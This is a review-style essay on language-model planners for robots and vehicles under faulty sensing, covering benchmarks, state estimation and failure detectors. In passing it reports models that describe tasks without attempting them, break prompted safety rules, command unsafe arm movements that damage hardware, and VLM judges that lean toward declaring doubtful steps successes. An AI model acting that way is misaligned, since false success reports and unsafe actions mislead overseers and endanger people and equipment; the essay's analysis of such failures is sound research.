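Tests on real robots include the false readings that Ego2World omits, but they provide less evidence. Lima and colleagues at the German research centre DFKI built a system for an indoor robot with one arm, then adapted it to an agricultural robot in about a day. One language model sorts spoken requests into conversation and tasks. A second, OpenAI's o3, plans and calls the robot's skills one at a time. A third checks the log and returns the task to o3 if o3 has described it without attempting it.

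The indoor robot usually completed its tasks, but it sometimes put objects down without checking that there was room. In the longest test, it had to gather everything from several tables onto one. It placed a box there without looking again, which worked only because the table was still fairly empty. Later, it drove back to another table to check for leftover objects, apparently because the planner treated its information as out of date. So the planner could detect stale information, but did not do so consistently. The model also occasionally broke safety rules in long tasks, even though the researchers had put them in several parts of the prompt.

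In another test, the user asked for "any tool I can use to screw with". The model chose a screwdriver over a power drill because it was lighter, although the prompt described the screwdriver as harder to grasp. The robot then planned a grasp that would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. This failure is hard to assign to one component, because either a better choice of tool or a grasping skill that rejected the motion would have avoided it.

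The system could also plan around a known limit on its sensing. The robot cannot inspect a table while it carries a full box, because turning the arm to look would tip out the contents. When told to bring such a box to table 2, it first went to look at the table, then fetched the box and put it down in the space it had seen. The prompt had described this limitation, but it could not have described the knocked camera because no one knew about that fault.

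These observations come from individual runs, and the agricultural tests took place in simulation. Lima and colleagues do not report success rates or a comparison planner, so the observations show that the failures happen, but not how often, or whether a conventional planner would have had fewer of them.

Da Mota Bruno, Sim and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, tested a planner that first assigns a command to one of 28 categories and then generates actions from that category's template. On a Toyota service robot in a mock home, all ten plans were valid, but the robot completed only six of the tasks. In one failure, the vision software did not find a bottle of green tea under the room's lighting. In another, the robot had the right person in view for the whole trial but did not identify them within 30 seconds. In a third, the robot's estimate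 of its own position had drifted, so it performed the next step from the wrong place. The paper does not describe the fourth failure in the same detail.

Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate reliably (it could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%), and the researchers present them only as a way to find out which layers fail. They attribute all four failures to execution and argue that the planner cannot inspect errors in perception or localisation, so it may repeat them under the same conditions.

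That attribution depends on the planner's job being only to write a valid sequence, which it did ten times out of ten. If its job is to get the tea, stopping after one empty detection was also a planning failure, because the robot could have looked again from elsewhere. The researchers propose this as an improvement, but it would only help with the first two failures. When the robot drifted, its planner received no empty result or timeout to indicate that the robot had not arrived.

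### Where current models fail

Since September 2026, several groups have let frontier models control robot arms directly, without ready-made skills. This removes one layer that could contribute to failures, but the models must also set precise positions that an LLM planner would normally leave to a controller.

*ROSWORLD* (2026) isolates the effect of acting through a robot by having five models attempt the same 40 computer tasks twice, once through software and once with a robot that had to operate the device physically. Through software, the models completed 31 to 39 tasks. With a simple rigid probe, GPT-6 Astra completed 23, GPT-6.1 Sol 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 11, while the other two completed none. Of these 49 physical successes, 48 were on tasks that the same model had also completed through software. Overall, models usually failed physically at tasks they had completed through software.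 *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found a similar gap for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on 73% of tasks that mainly tested understanding and 33% to 36% of those that required long sequences, complex manipulation or precision. However, this comparison used different tasks, which may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual actions in 12 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had to state what each action was meant to achieve, and another instance of the same model judged from the images whether the action had achieved it. Failed grasps were the most common problem, and three in five of them happened as the gripper closed, often because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth. Only 0.2% of failed actions counted as a wrong choice of object, category or order.

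This suggests that almost all errors occur in physical execution and almost none in the model's decisions, but that result depends heavily on how a wrong choice is defined. An action counts as a wrong choice only if it contradicts the agent's stated intention. If the agent wrongly decides that the task calls for the red cup, says so, and picks up the red cup, the judge records a success. The 0.2% therefore measures how faithfully the model carries out its intentions, not how often those intentions rested on a false belief.

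One kind of false belief was detectable. In 9.5% of the grasp failures, the agent kept lifting or carrying an object after the gripper had lost it. The agents eventually recovered from 57.7% of all failed actions, but from only about a third of those in which an object was slightly misaligned. The judge is also fallible. It agreed with people on both the outcome and the cause for 71% of 400 test actions. Agreement rose above 90% after the people reconsidered the disputed cases, but reconsidering only those cases could not have lowered it.

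*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative evidence on real sensors. The study tested nine models on a two-armed robot with six tasks, 20 trials per task and at most 40 actions per trial. In one task, the robot had to stack bowls that it could lift only by pinching the thin rim. The gripper gave the same reading after a good pinch as after closing on nothing, so the only reliable check was to try to lift the bowl. The stronger models did this consistently, but the weaker ones often took the reading to mean that the gripper was empty and grasped again at a bowl they were already holding. Five models completed the task in at least 70% of trials, and the other four in at most 25%.

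All the models had to cope with an arm that sagged under its own weight and with misleading camera angles, and the stronger ones were better at recognising and compensating for both. This is more evidence that physical faults affect some planners more than others, and it suggests that better models will help. The best average score on the six tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The highest was still only 48%, with partial credit, and many of the remaining low scores came from irreversible mistakes, such as knocking an object off the table.

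Better manipulation would not necessarily fix failures in the planning layer. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models separately from low-level control, and the best one scored 40%, against 95% for people, though those models are now more than a year old.

### What common benchmarks leave out

| Test | Degraded sensing | Can the plan change? | Other planners with the same information? |
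|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Positions up to 0.5 seconds old | No | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Lost frames, obstruction, noise, moved camera | Yes | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Missing or old information, no false readings | Yes | Yes |
| Lima and colleagues | Whatever occurred on the robot | Yes | No |
| Da Mota Bruno and colleagues | Whatever occurred on the robot | Within a template | No |
| Leet and colleagues | Arm sag, camera angles, ambiguous grip readings | Yes | Yes |

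None of these tests gradually increases a persistent sensor bias to measure when replanning stops helping. The stage-wise study of degraded images traced single disturbances through to the plan, but its planner was not a language model. Tests of language models tend to simplify the sensing instead. HEAL, for example, gave models a written description of the scene and never let them act on it. LERa let a model replan using deliberately unreliable verdicts on its actions, but the errors were random from one verdict to the next.

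Joy's simulation also leaves out planning time. An episode lasted at most 5.25 simulated seconds but took 15.8 seconds to run with Llama-3, so the simulated world must have paused while the model planned. A real robot keeps holding its arm up during that wait. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes spent so long reasoning with the arm in a strenuous position that a motor overheated and ended the trial.

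Unsafe movements in simulation also don't damage any hardware. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first in simulation, ahead of 40 published robot policies, with an average success rate of 22%. According to Leet and colleagues, the same researchers stopped their tests on real arms after 33 trials because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. Those trials would have been counted as ordinary failures in a success rate.

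Some recorded failures may reflect how the test defines success rather than what the robot did. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found about a quarter of failed episodes involved a success condition that the instruction did not mention or even contradicted. A matched baseline helps here as well, since a hidden condition should count against every planner that follows the instruction.

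Very hard benchmarks are of little use for measuring the effect of faults, because a model that fails every task cannot do any worse with a faulty camera. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three frontier models completed none of 25 realistic simulated tasks, and the best of them completed 32% of an easier set. The effect of injected faults is easiest to measure on tasks that the planner can usually complete without them.

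## Can a language model repair a bad state estimate?

A language model has no sensors of its own, so it cannot measure how far off the knocked camera is. It can contribute only general knowledge, such as that velocity sensors sometimes drift or that apples are usually in kitchens, and whatever it can infer from the readings it receives. In some systems, the model writes the state estimate itself from the observations. In others, a statistical estimator such as a Kalman filter computes the estimate, and the model supplies a starting guess or changes the weight of a sensor. In a more cautious design, a separate program maintains the estimate and the model only chooses actions.

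### When the model writes the state

In *STEP* (Gramopadhye, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026), a language model takes over a half-finished assembly job in simulation. A person starts building one of eight structures from five wooden blocks, then hands over to the robot. GPT-4o uses a photograph to fill in a record with four fields per block: what the block rests on, which way up it is, which way its top face points, and where it sits on the block below. The model then predicts the remaining actions and what the record will be after each one. Ordinary code counts how many of the 20 fields in each predicted record differ from the finished structure, cuts the plan where that count is lowest, and has the model continue from there.

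The structured record improved the plans, mainly early in the job. When the person had completed 30% of the actions, 85% of the planned actions were executable with the record, compared with 64% for the same model without it. At 90% completion, the figures were 82% with the record and 81% without. The scoring also somewhat favoured the record, because the researchers picked a placement at random when the other planner's actions did not specify one. The extra model calls increased planning time from 18 seconds to 148.

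The record became less accurate as the blocks piled up, averaging 2.5 wrong fields at the 30% mark and 4.9 at the 90% mark, but this made little difference to the plans. Halfway through the job, plans that began from a perfect record ended 3.9 fields from the goal, and those that began from the model's own record ended 4.1 fields from it. One reason may be that the model was not given the record when it chose the actions, because Gramopadhye and colleagues found that adding state or image information at that stage made the plans worse. The benefit seems to come much more from making the model track its own progress than from accurate perception. An engineer can easily spot a wrong entry in such a record, but the system never checks the blocks again to correct one.

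### Filling in a blind area

Guessing is harder to avoid when part of the scene is missing. In *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) blacked out traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians or bicycles in a simulated car's camera images. Their system, LLM-RCO, then took control of the car. Its multimodal model guessed what the blacked-out area contained and how it was moving, and chose between driving on carefully and stopping to look. Ordinary code checked each action before the car carried it out, and triggered a new plan if the blind area had changed between frames.

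The tested models were good at guessing hidden traffic lights and stop signs, which stand in predictable places, but poor at guessing pedestrians and bicycles. They often chose to stop when the car could have driven on. Training a small model on video clips with missing objects made its guesses about pedestrians and bicycles more accurate.

The effect on driving was modest. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a safety factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation. With a full view, the driving agent InterFuser scored 71.3 out of 100.

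| Hidden objects | Without the language model | With it (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 27.4 | 30.7 |
| Stop signs | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Pedestrians | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Bicycles | 36.5 | 41.8 |

The language model recovered between 3% and 15% of the lost points, and these gains are about as small as the variation between runs.

A weaker driving agent, TransFuser, gained much more in a test with hidden bicycles and a time limit. Its score rose from 5.0 to 27.1, twice what it scored with a full view. That is possible because it covered only a third of the route and so had fewer chances to hit anything. Hu and colleagues also added the parts of their system one at a time. The model's planner brought the score to 9.2, and its guesses about hidden hazards brought it to 15.3. The largest gain, to 26.5, came from the rule-based check, which is ordinary code that stopped the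 car from following an outdated plan.

Common-sense guesses about a blind area can make driving safer or more dangerous. The thought that a pedestrian might be behind a missing patch of the image is a good reason to slow down, even if nobody is there. But LLM-RCO's model outputs statements such as "Bicycle, oncoming at a constant speed", with no probability attached, and the system can treat this as a reason to keep moving. If the patch hides a child instead, the car has acted on a guess as if it were a fact. LLM-RCO also has an advantage over many robots, because it has exact information about which part of the image is missing.

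### A guess as a starting belief

A guess does less damage if later observations can correct it. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a language model this way in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*. A simulated robot knows the rooms and surfaces of a home but not where the object it needs is. Before the search, GPT-4o answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether a toaster is most likely in the kitchen, bathroom, living room or garage. The robot uses the probabilities GPT-4o assigns to the answer letters as its starting belief.

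From then on, a Bayesian filter updates the belief, accounting for how much of each surface the robot could see. Suppose the belief that an apple is on the table starts at 50%, and the robot sees 40% of the table but no apple. With the study's assumed detection error of 1%, the probability falls to 38%. If the robot had seen the whole table, the probability would have fallen to 1%. The filter can also use similarity between objects, so that finding a banana makes it more likely that the apple is nearby. A program computes this similarity from descriptions supplied by the language model, which also switches the rule off for objects such as light switches, since people install them in every room.

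The researchers compared this with a version in which GPT-4o alone updated the belief. The model received the current belief, the place just searched, how much of it was visible, and what the robot found there, and its answer became the new belief. The table shows how many more replans each method needed than the best of the six methods tested, averaged over 50 homes per layout.

| Rooms / surfaces | Plain Bayesian updates | Bayesian updates with similarity | Model-only updates | Model's starting guess, then Bayesian updates with similarity |
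|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 8 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 / 16 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 18.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 / 12 | 17.2 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 0 |
| 6 / 24 | 25.9 | 7.9 | 17.9 | 0 |
| 8 / 16 | 19.8 | 10.6 | 21.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 / 32 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that updates by the model alone are worse than Bayesian ones is too strong as a general claim. Compared with plain Bayesian updates, model-only updates caused more replanning in only three of the six layouts, and they took less total time in all six. But plain Bayesian updates use no common sense, so the fairer comparison is between model-only updates and Bayesian updates that use similarity. Both start from the same uniform belief and can learn from other objects found along the way, and the Bayesian version needed fewer replans in every layout.

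The difference was clearest when the researchers placed objects at random, which made common sense misleading. The Bayesian methods always finished, while model-only updates hit the limit of 100 replans in three of five homes. This is probably because the filter uses the guess once and then lowers its probability after each failed search, whereas a model that guesses afresh each time can keep returning to the kitchen because apples are usually in kitchens.

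On a real robot, the combined method took 100 seconds and plain Bayesian updates took 365, but this was a single small task with three surfaces. The study is good evidence that language models can help a robot look for things it cannot see. It provides little evidence about faulty sensors, because the filter assumed a detection error of 1% and a knocked or dirty camera may have a much higher error rate.

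### Changing the weight of a sensor

The best example of a language model helping with false sensor readings is a simulated underwater vehicle in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The vehicle estimates its position with a Kalman filter that combines GPS fixes with readings from a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed with sound. Partway through the run, the velocity log began to report a false sideways speed of 0.8 metres per second and kept reporting it. With its settings unchanged, the filter's sideways error peaked at about 3.3 metres. In the other run, the language model changed three of the filter's variances when the system detected the fault, and the error peaked at about 0.8 metres, 76% lower.

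| Variance | Multiplied by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted changes in velocity | 8 | The filter relies less on its own velocity prediction, which past false readings have already distorted |
| GPS error | 0.5 | Each GPS fix moves the estimate further |
| Velocity log error | 20 | Each velocity reading moves the estimate less |

A Kalman filter's weights depend on the ratios between its variances, so these numbers are best read together. Relative to the filter's own prediction, the velocity log's variance rose by a factor of only 20/8, or 2.5. The GPS variance fell by a factor of 16. The change therefore mostly makes the filter follow the GPS more closely.

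A simplified filter illustrates why this works. A false 0.8 metres per second adds 1.6 metres of error in each two-second cycle. If each GPS fix then removes a fraction k of the accumulated error, the error settles at

1.6 × (1 − k)/k metres

The error is 3.2 metres with k = 1/3 and 0.8 metres with k = 2/3, close to the two reported peaks. In the real filter, the lower weight of the velocity log also contributes to the reduction. The model has limited how far the bias can pull the estimate, but the bias remains. Without GPS, k is zero, and the error in this simplified filter would grow by 48 metres a minute regardless of the GPS setting.

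This is a serious limit for an underwater vehicle, since GPS signals barely penetrate water. The comparison also used a weak baseline, a filter with fixed variances. Engineers have long used adaptive filters, which adjust their variances automatically when predictions and measurements disagree. Engineers can also add the sensor's bias to the quantities the filter estimates, which would let it subtract the false 0.8 metres per second. Chen and colleagues tested neither method. Their result shows that a language model can choose a sensible correction, but not that it is better than the standard ones.

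They also did not test what happens when the model misidentifies the faulty sensor. Before the new variances take effect, a program checks that they are mathematically valid and within set limits, but it cannot determine which sensor is faulty. If the GPS had drifted and the model had made the same changes, the estimate would have followed the bad GPS readings more closely, and the changes would still have passed the check.

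### The lake test

Chen and colleagues also tested the system in a lake, with a steering fault but no sensor fault. They removed the vehicle's lower rudder before launch and gave it a route with a turning radius of 4 metres at 2 knots. The vehicle could not follow the first turn. After its measured distance from the route exceeded 3 metres for five consecutive readings, or half a second, the language model proposed a radius of 12 metres at 1 knot. Sideways acceleration in a turn is the speed squared divided by the radius, so the new plan cut the demand on the remaining rudder by a factor of 12.

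Before the vehicle received the new route, a solver made three checks:

- **Boundary:** every waypoint, and points sampled along every turn, must keep a safe distance from the shore.
- **Speed:** the speed must lie within the vehicle's limits, and the rudder must be able to supply the sideways force for the turn.
- **Turning radius:** the radius must be at least L/(2 sin δ), where L is the vehicle's length and δ is the largest effective rudder angle with the fault.

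The route passed all three on the first attempt, and the vehicle completed its mission. In a separate run with both rudders, the system raised no false alarm.

The lake test demonstrated the whole chain working on real hardware, but it was not a hard test of the model. In turning trials before the experiment, the researchers had estimated the damaged vehicle's minimum turning radius at about 10 metres. They used that estimate to calibrate the solver for this fault and to choose a first route that the vehicle could not follow. The prompt also listed the solver's physical limits. If the 10-metre minimum was among them, the model needed very little diagnosis to propose 12 metres. The solver accepted the only plan it received, so the test provides no evidence about how well it rejects bad plans.

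The model ran on shore and communicated with the vehicle over a mobile network, although the system is meant for vehicles that cannot rely on communication. The paper reports one run per condition. A deviation of 3 metres triggered replanning, although the receiver's stated GPS accuracy was ±10 metres, and the healthy vehicle came within 20 cm of the 3-metre threshold. GPS errors often last longer than half a second, so in another run a healthy vehicle might well have replanned around a fault it did not have. The solver's three checks would not have caught this, because they test the route and assume that the position is right.

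### Leaving the belief to another program

One response to a language model's unreliable updates is to stop it from making them. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) run a Bayesian filter outside the model and show the model only the resulting probabilities, not the history of actions and observations. They do this because two histories that support the same belief can lead a language model to different actions when their wording differs. Estimate-Verify-Update, by contrast, has the model revise its own description.

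The test used a classic problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates which door is safe 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door it indicates is safe has an expected result of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two sounds that agree, the probability that the door is safe rises to 97% and the expected result to +6.7 points.

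GPT-4o always opened a door immediately when it received only the latest sound or kept its own belief in words, and in each case it chose correctly in 32 of 40 games (80%). With the filter's probabilities, it usually listened first and chose correctly in 38 of 40 (95%). But when Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same setup again for another comparison, it chose correctly in only 21 of 25 games (84%), so the true advantage may be smaller. On a larger problem with 64 possible states, the filter's probabilities gave no clear gain, and the model that kept its belief in words had the highest average score. The abstract mentions six baselines and ten variations of the design, but the researchers ran only two of the baselines and three of the variations because of budget limits.

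The filter also needs a correct model of the sensor. If the listening device broke and gave random answers, two sounds that agreed would still produce a belief of 97%, but the agent would be right only half the time. A language model might detect the fault if it were given the history, but this design does not provide it. When the researchers disabled the part of the filter that uses observations, the model received the same 50:50 belief at every turn, and in 23 of 25 games it kept listening until time ran out.

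Azran and colleagues also keep the belief in a separate program, but they don't use the model to plan. The VLM supplies only probabilities for statements about the scene, and the program combines successive answers by multiplying their odds. If the VLM is 80% sure that the robot is holding a book, the odds are 4 to 1, and a second such answer raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. A planner then collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works from all of them. If a bowl might be in a closed cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first, which does no harm if the bowl is elsewhere.

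Because a VLM's answers can change sharply from one image to the next, replanning at every contradiction would never end. The system replans in only three situations:

- **Improbable plan:** the states for which the plan was made have become too unlikely.
- **Unsafe action:** the next action's requirements do not hold in every state that is still likely.
- **Exhausted plan:** the robot has carried out the whole plan, but the goal is probably not met.

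In a simulated household, using GPT-4.1, this did much better than either of the usual arrangements:

| | VLM writes the plan | VLM labels taken as certain | VLM labels with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks solved | 20% | 40% | 87% |
| Medium tasks solved | 7% | 21% | 57% |
| Hard tasks solved | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Planner calls per hard task | 17.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 |

On medium and hard tasks, using probabilities instead of treating labels as certain did not make the first plan valid more often. The improvement on those tasks must have come later, as the robot accumulated evidence in its belief and kept plans that were still reasonable.

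The percentages are consistent with only 15, 14 and 9 tasks. The researchers also left out whole families of tasks because the planning software sometimes never returned an answer. They attribute this to third-party software, which is fair when comparing ideas, but a robot relying on such a planner would sometimes be left without a plan.

Multiplying odds also treats each answer as independent evidence. If a radio behind the gripper looks like a book in five successive images, and the VLM is 80% sure each time, the belief that it is a book reaches 99.9%. The paper proves that repeated observations eventually lead to a sound plan, but the proof doesn't cover persistent misreadings like this one, because it assumes that the VLM gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one whenever it answers.

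### Should the model have access to the estimator?

The best argument for access is that engineers cannot list every fault in advance. In another of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a current pushed the vehicle sideways at 0.3 metres per second. The same system responded with a new route and a constant rudder correction of about 11.5 degrees, and the vehicle reached its target. The model produced a different kind of remedy for each problem: a wider turn for a missing rudder, a steering correction for a current, and new variances for a faulty sensor. A filter on its own only adjusts numbers within a predesigned structure, so it cannot identify a fault outside that structure, such as a missing rudder.

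A language model may be unable to repair a bad state estimate because different causes can produce the same readings. If a vehicle has no GPS and its velocity log reports sideways motion, the log might be faulty or a current might be pushing the vehicle. The vehicle should ignore the reading in the first case and steer against the current in the second. If the data cannot distinguish the two cases, the model cannot determine which is true by reasoning alone. It can identify which is more common, which is useful as a starting belief but dangerous if the system records it as a diagnosis.

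These arguments are compatible if the model can propose a change but the system checks it before applying it. The system could run the filter with both the old and the proposed variances for a few cycles and keep whichever better predicts the next readings from a sensor that is not under suspicion. This would take little computation and catch many wrong diagnoses. For the knocked camera, it would work only if the robot compared its predictions with something other than the camera, such as the point where the gripper touches the cup.

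## Can the system tell that a step has failed?

Suppose the robot's gripper closes on air beside the cup. If the system reports a failed grasp, the robot loses perhaps ten seconds on another attempt. If it reports success, the next plan assumes the robot is holding the cup, and the robot ends up recording the cup as delivered. The later steps may pass their own checks, because the robot did reach the shelf and the gripper did open. Someone looking for the cup later wouldn't know whether it was on the table, on the floor or somewhere along the route.

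A false success occurs when the system records a failed step as successful. Agents often fail to catch false information once it is in their records. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information that software agents (not robots) received and found that the agents often passed it on without noticing the change.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest way to detect a failed step is to check the return code from the controller that carried out the action. A gripper that closes completely is probably empty, and an arm that stops short of its target has probably hit something. This check needs no camera, but it covers only what the controller measures. In Leet and colleagues' tests with thin-rimmed bowls, the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl.

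Software can also compare the expected state with the observed one. After a grasp, holding(cup) should be true and on(cup, table) should be false, and the perception software tests both. If it gets either one wrong, the comparison will be wrong too. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) notes that translating images into symbols or code can discard the fine visual detail that reveals a subtle failure.

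A VLM can check for failure directly from images. It takes the instruction and pictures of the attempt as input, and outputs whether the action succeeded. The same VLM can be used with many different robots.

The remaining kind of monitor estimates the uncertainty of the model that chose the action, for example from how much the model's answers vary or from its internal activations. This kind can raise an alarm before the action is over. However, a monitor that reads a model's internal activations works only with that model (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, *FailBench*, 2026).

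### VLMs as judges

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to check both plans and completed actions. Recordings of failures are scarce, so they created failures by altering successful runs. In a simulator, they changed one action so that, for example, the gripper stayed open or put the object in the wrong place. For real recordings, they kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. This produced more than 36,000 examples, about 31,000 of them for training.

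When checking execution, Guardian recognised 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones. It caught 85% to 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress, missed its grasp, left the gripper open or handled the wrong object. Its misses were concentrated in cases where the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state, of which it caught only 61%. These figures combine four test sets, two of which came from the same process as the training data, so they probably overstate how well Guardian would perform on a new robot.

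*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller detector, with 3 billion parameters, on simulated recordings. Half of them were paired with a wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" when the robot lifts the red one. The detector correctly classified 91% of new recordings from the same simulator. It also flagged 89% of 400 failures from another simulator, but that test contained no successes, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. The detector may be biased towards that answer, since the version trained only in simulation flagged about 92% of the failures in real recordings, but also 68% of the successes. Retraining part of the detector on real recordings raised its accuracy on them from 62% to 74%, about the same as a general-purpose VLM achieved without such training.

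FailBench is a harder test of whether detectors work outside their training conditions. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors on the same 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them real. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing scores 50%. The first three columns below give plain accuracy on execution, which Pacaud and colleagues measured on real-world test sets.

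| Detector | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA | FailBench (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 86% | 77% | 85% | 63% |
| I-FailSense | 43% | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 77% | 79% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | | | 77% |

Guardian did well on the two FailBench sources that its developers created. On the other eleven sources that contain both successes and failures, it averaged 60%, while the general-purpose model it was built from averaged 64%. All five models trained specifically to detect failures scored below the models they started from, although two of the differences were tiny. Training on one collection of failures apparently helps a model recognise failures in that collection but not in others.

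The detectors did best when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On precise assembly, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, the best score was 60%. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of one strong model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it tended to judge doubtful cases to be successes, which is more dangerous for a planner than judging them to be failures. In one failed grasp, a bunch of grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, but two other views showed it still on the table. The VLM received all three views and answered "success".

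Simple remedies helped little. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 77.3% to 79.7%. A majority vote among the three best detectors added about two points and roughly tripled the cost. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may judge better, although GPT-6 Astra made mistakes as a judge in AgentRoboCritic.

### Most alarms can be false

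Take Guardian's own figures at face value, and suppose that a plan has 20 steps, each of which fails 5% of the time. On average there will be 19 successes and one failure, so

missed failures = 1 × 0.24 = 0.24

false alarms = 19 × 0.09 = 1.71

share of alarms that are real = 0.76/(0.76 + 1.71) = 31%

Guardian, the failure detector, classifies 90% of steps correctly, but about two in three of its alarms are false because only 5% of steps fail. It is still useful, since without it the system would miss every failure instead of a quarter of them. The false alarms are less apparent in benchmarks, where about half the examples are failures and 89% of Guardian's alarms would be real. If only 1% of steps failed, 8% of its alarms would be real.

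A less accurate detector might recognise 63% of successes and 63% of failures, in line with Guardian's FailBench average. It would raise seven false alarms in 20 steps, and only 8% of its alarms would be real.

The harm from false alarms depends on how often the needless replans they trigger spoil a good step. Suppose replanning repairs 90% of the failures Guardian catches. If 95% of steps succeed to begin with, the detector improves the overall result unless more than 40% of the needless replans spoil a good step. If 99% of steps succeed, the limit falls to about 8%.

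Pacaud and colleagues' trials on a real robot arm fit this pattern. A verifier checked each plan and each step, and the robot could retry up to three times. In half of the trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one.

| Verifier | Normal trials completed | Disturbed trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| The same VLM without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
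| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained verifier helped a great deal in the disturbed trials, where something had usually gone wrong. In normal trials, the robot did slightly worse with it than with no verifier, though the difference of six trials could be chance. Guardian helped in both conditions, but far more in the disturbed one.

If a detector outputs a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, an engineer can choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. The next table assumes that the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold reproduces Guardian's figures. It again covers 20 steps with a 5% failure rate.

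| Successes flagged by mistake | Failures caught | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 9% | 76% | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 94% | 5.7 | 0.06 |

If a missed failure is twice as bad as a needless replan, the threshold in the first row is best. If it is ten times as bad, the middle row is best, and if it is fifty times as bad, the last row is best. A robot that both tidies cups and switches off a stove should therefore use a different threshold for each job.

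### When one camera does both jobs

These calculations assume that the detector works equally well whatever caused the failure. Darkness or a blocked camera violates that assumption, because the robot uses the same images to aim and to check the result. If darkness raises the failure rate from 5% to 20% and lowers the share of failures caught from 76% to 40%, the expected number of missed failures in 20 steps rises from 0.24 to 2.4. If darkness affected only the robot's aim, the number would rise to 0.96.

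In a sample of 300 cases from three test sets, human annotators traced 68% to 93% of Guardian's errors to a wrong description of the images. The final answer always agreed with the written analysis, so better reasoning could have prevented only the remaining errors. In FailBench, Gemma's wrong answers had longer reasoning than its right ones (1,868 characters on average, against 1,464).

Extra cameras can help. Guardian's accuracy on execution averaged 72% with one view and 83% with several. But a second camera protects only against faults that the two don't share, such as mud on one lens. It doesn't help in a dark room, which affects both. Sensors for touch, force and motor current don't depend on light. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the detectors in the test used only images.

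The knocked camera is easier for a VLM judge to handle than darkness, because the gripper and the cup shift together in the image and the gap between them stays visible.

### Disagreement as a warning

Some detectors check for problems before the robot moves. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, University of Illinois, 2025) studies how LLM planners behave when their sensors are unreliable. The paper uses "hallucination" broadly, for any output that breaks a hard constraint, departs from the desired behaviour or is irrelevant. In the main test, four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters drove a simulated car on a highway. Each model read a text description of the surrounding cars and chose to accelerate, slow down, change lanes to the left or right, or do nothing.

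The researchers removed one or more kinds of information (position, speed, acceleration or lane), added noise, or changed the prompt's wording and order. They then sampled five answers to each altered prompt and measured the disagreement with entropy:

H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the share of the answers that chose action a. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the entropy is 0 if all five answers agree and 0.59 if three choose to accelerate, one to slow down and one to do nothing.

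Each scene allows 240 combinations of these changes, so a search program looked for the ones that caused the most disagreement. In 20 scenes per model, the fullest version of the search found at least three different actions among the five answers in about 60% of the combinations for Llama 3.2, 52% for Dolphin 3.0 and 24% for Qwen 3. (The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, was too slow for this part.)

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues then tested whether these results could predict disagreement in new scenes by looking up the most similar stored scene. For Qwen, the area under the curve was 0.85, so a randomly chosen uncertain moment got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen certain one 85% of the time. The false-alarm rate was 10.5%. For Llama, one version of the search scored 0.45, worse than guessing, and raised a false alarm at every moment when the model was consistent. But the percentages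 are consistent with a sample of only 33 moments for Llama, three of them without disagreement, so chance could easily explain that result.

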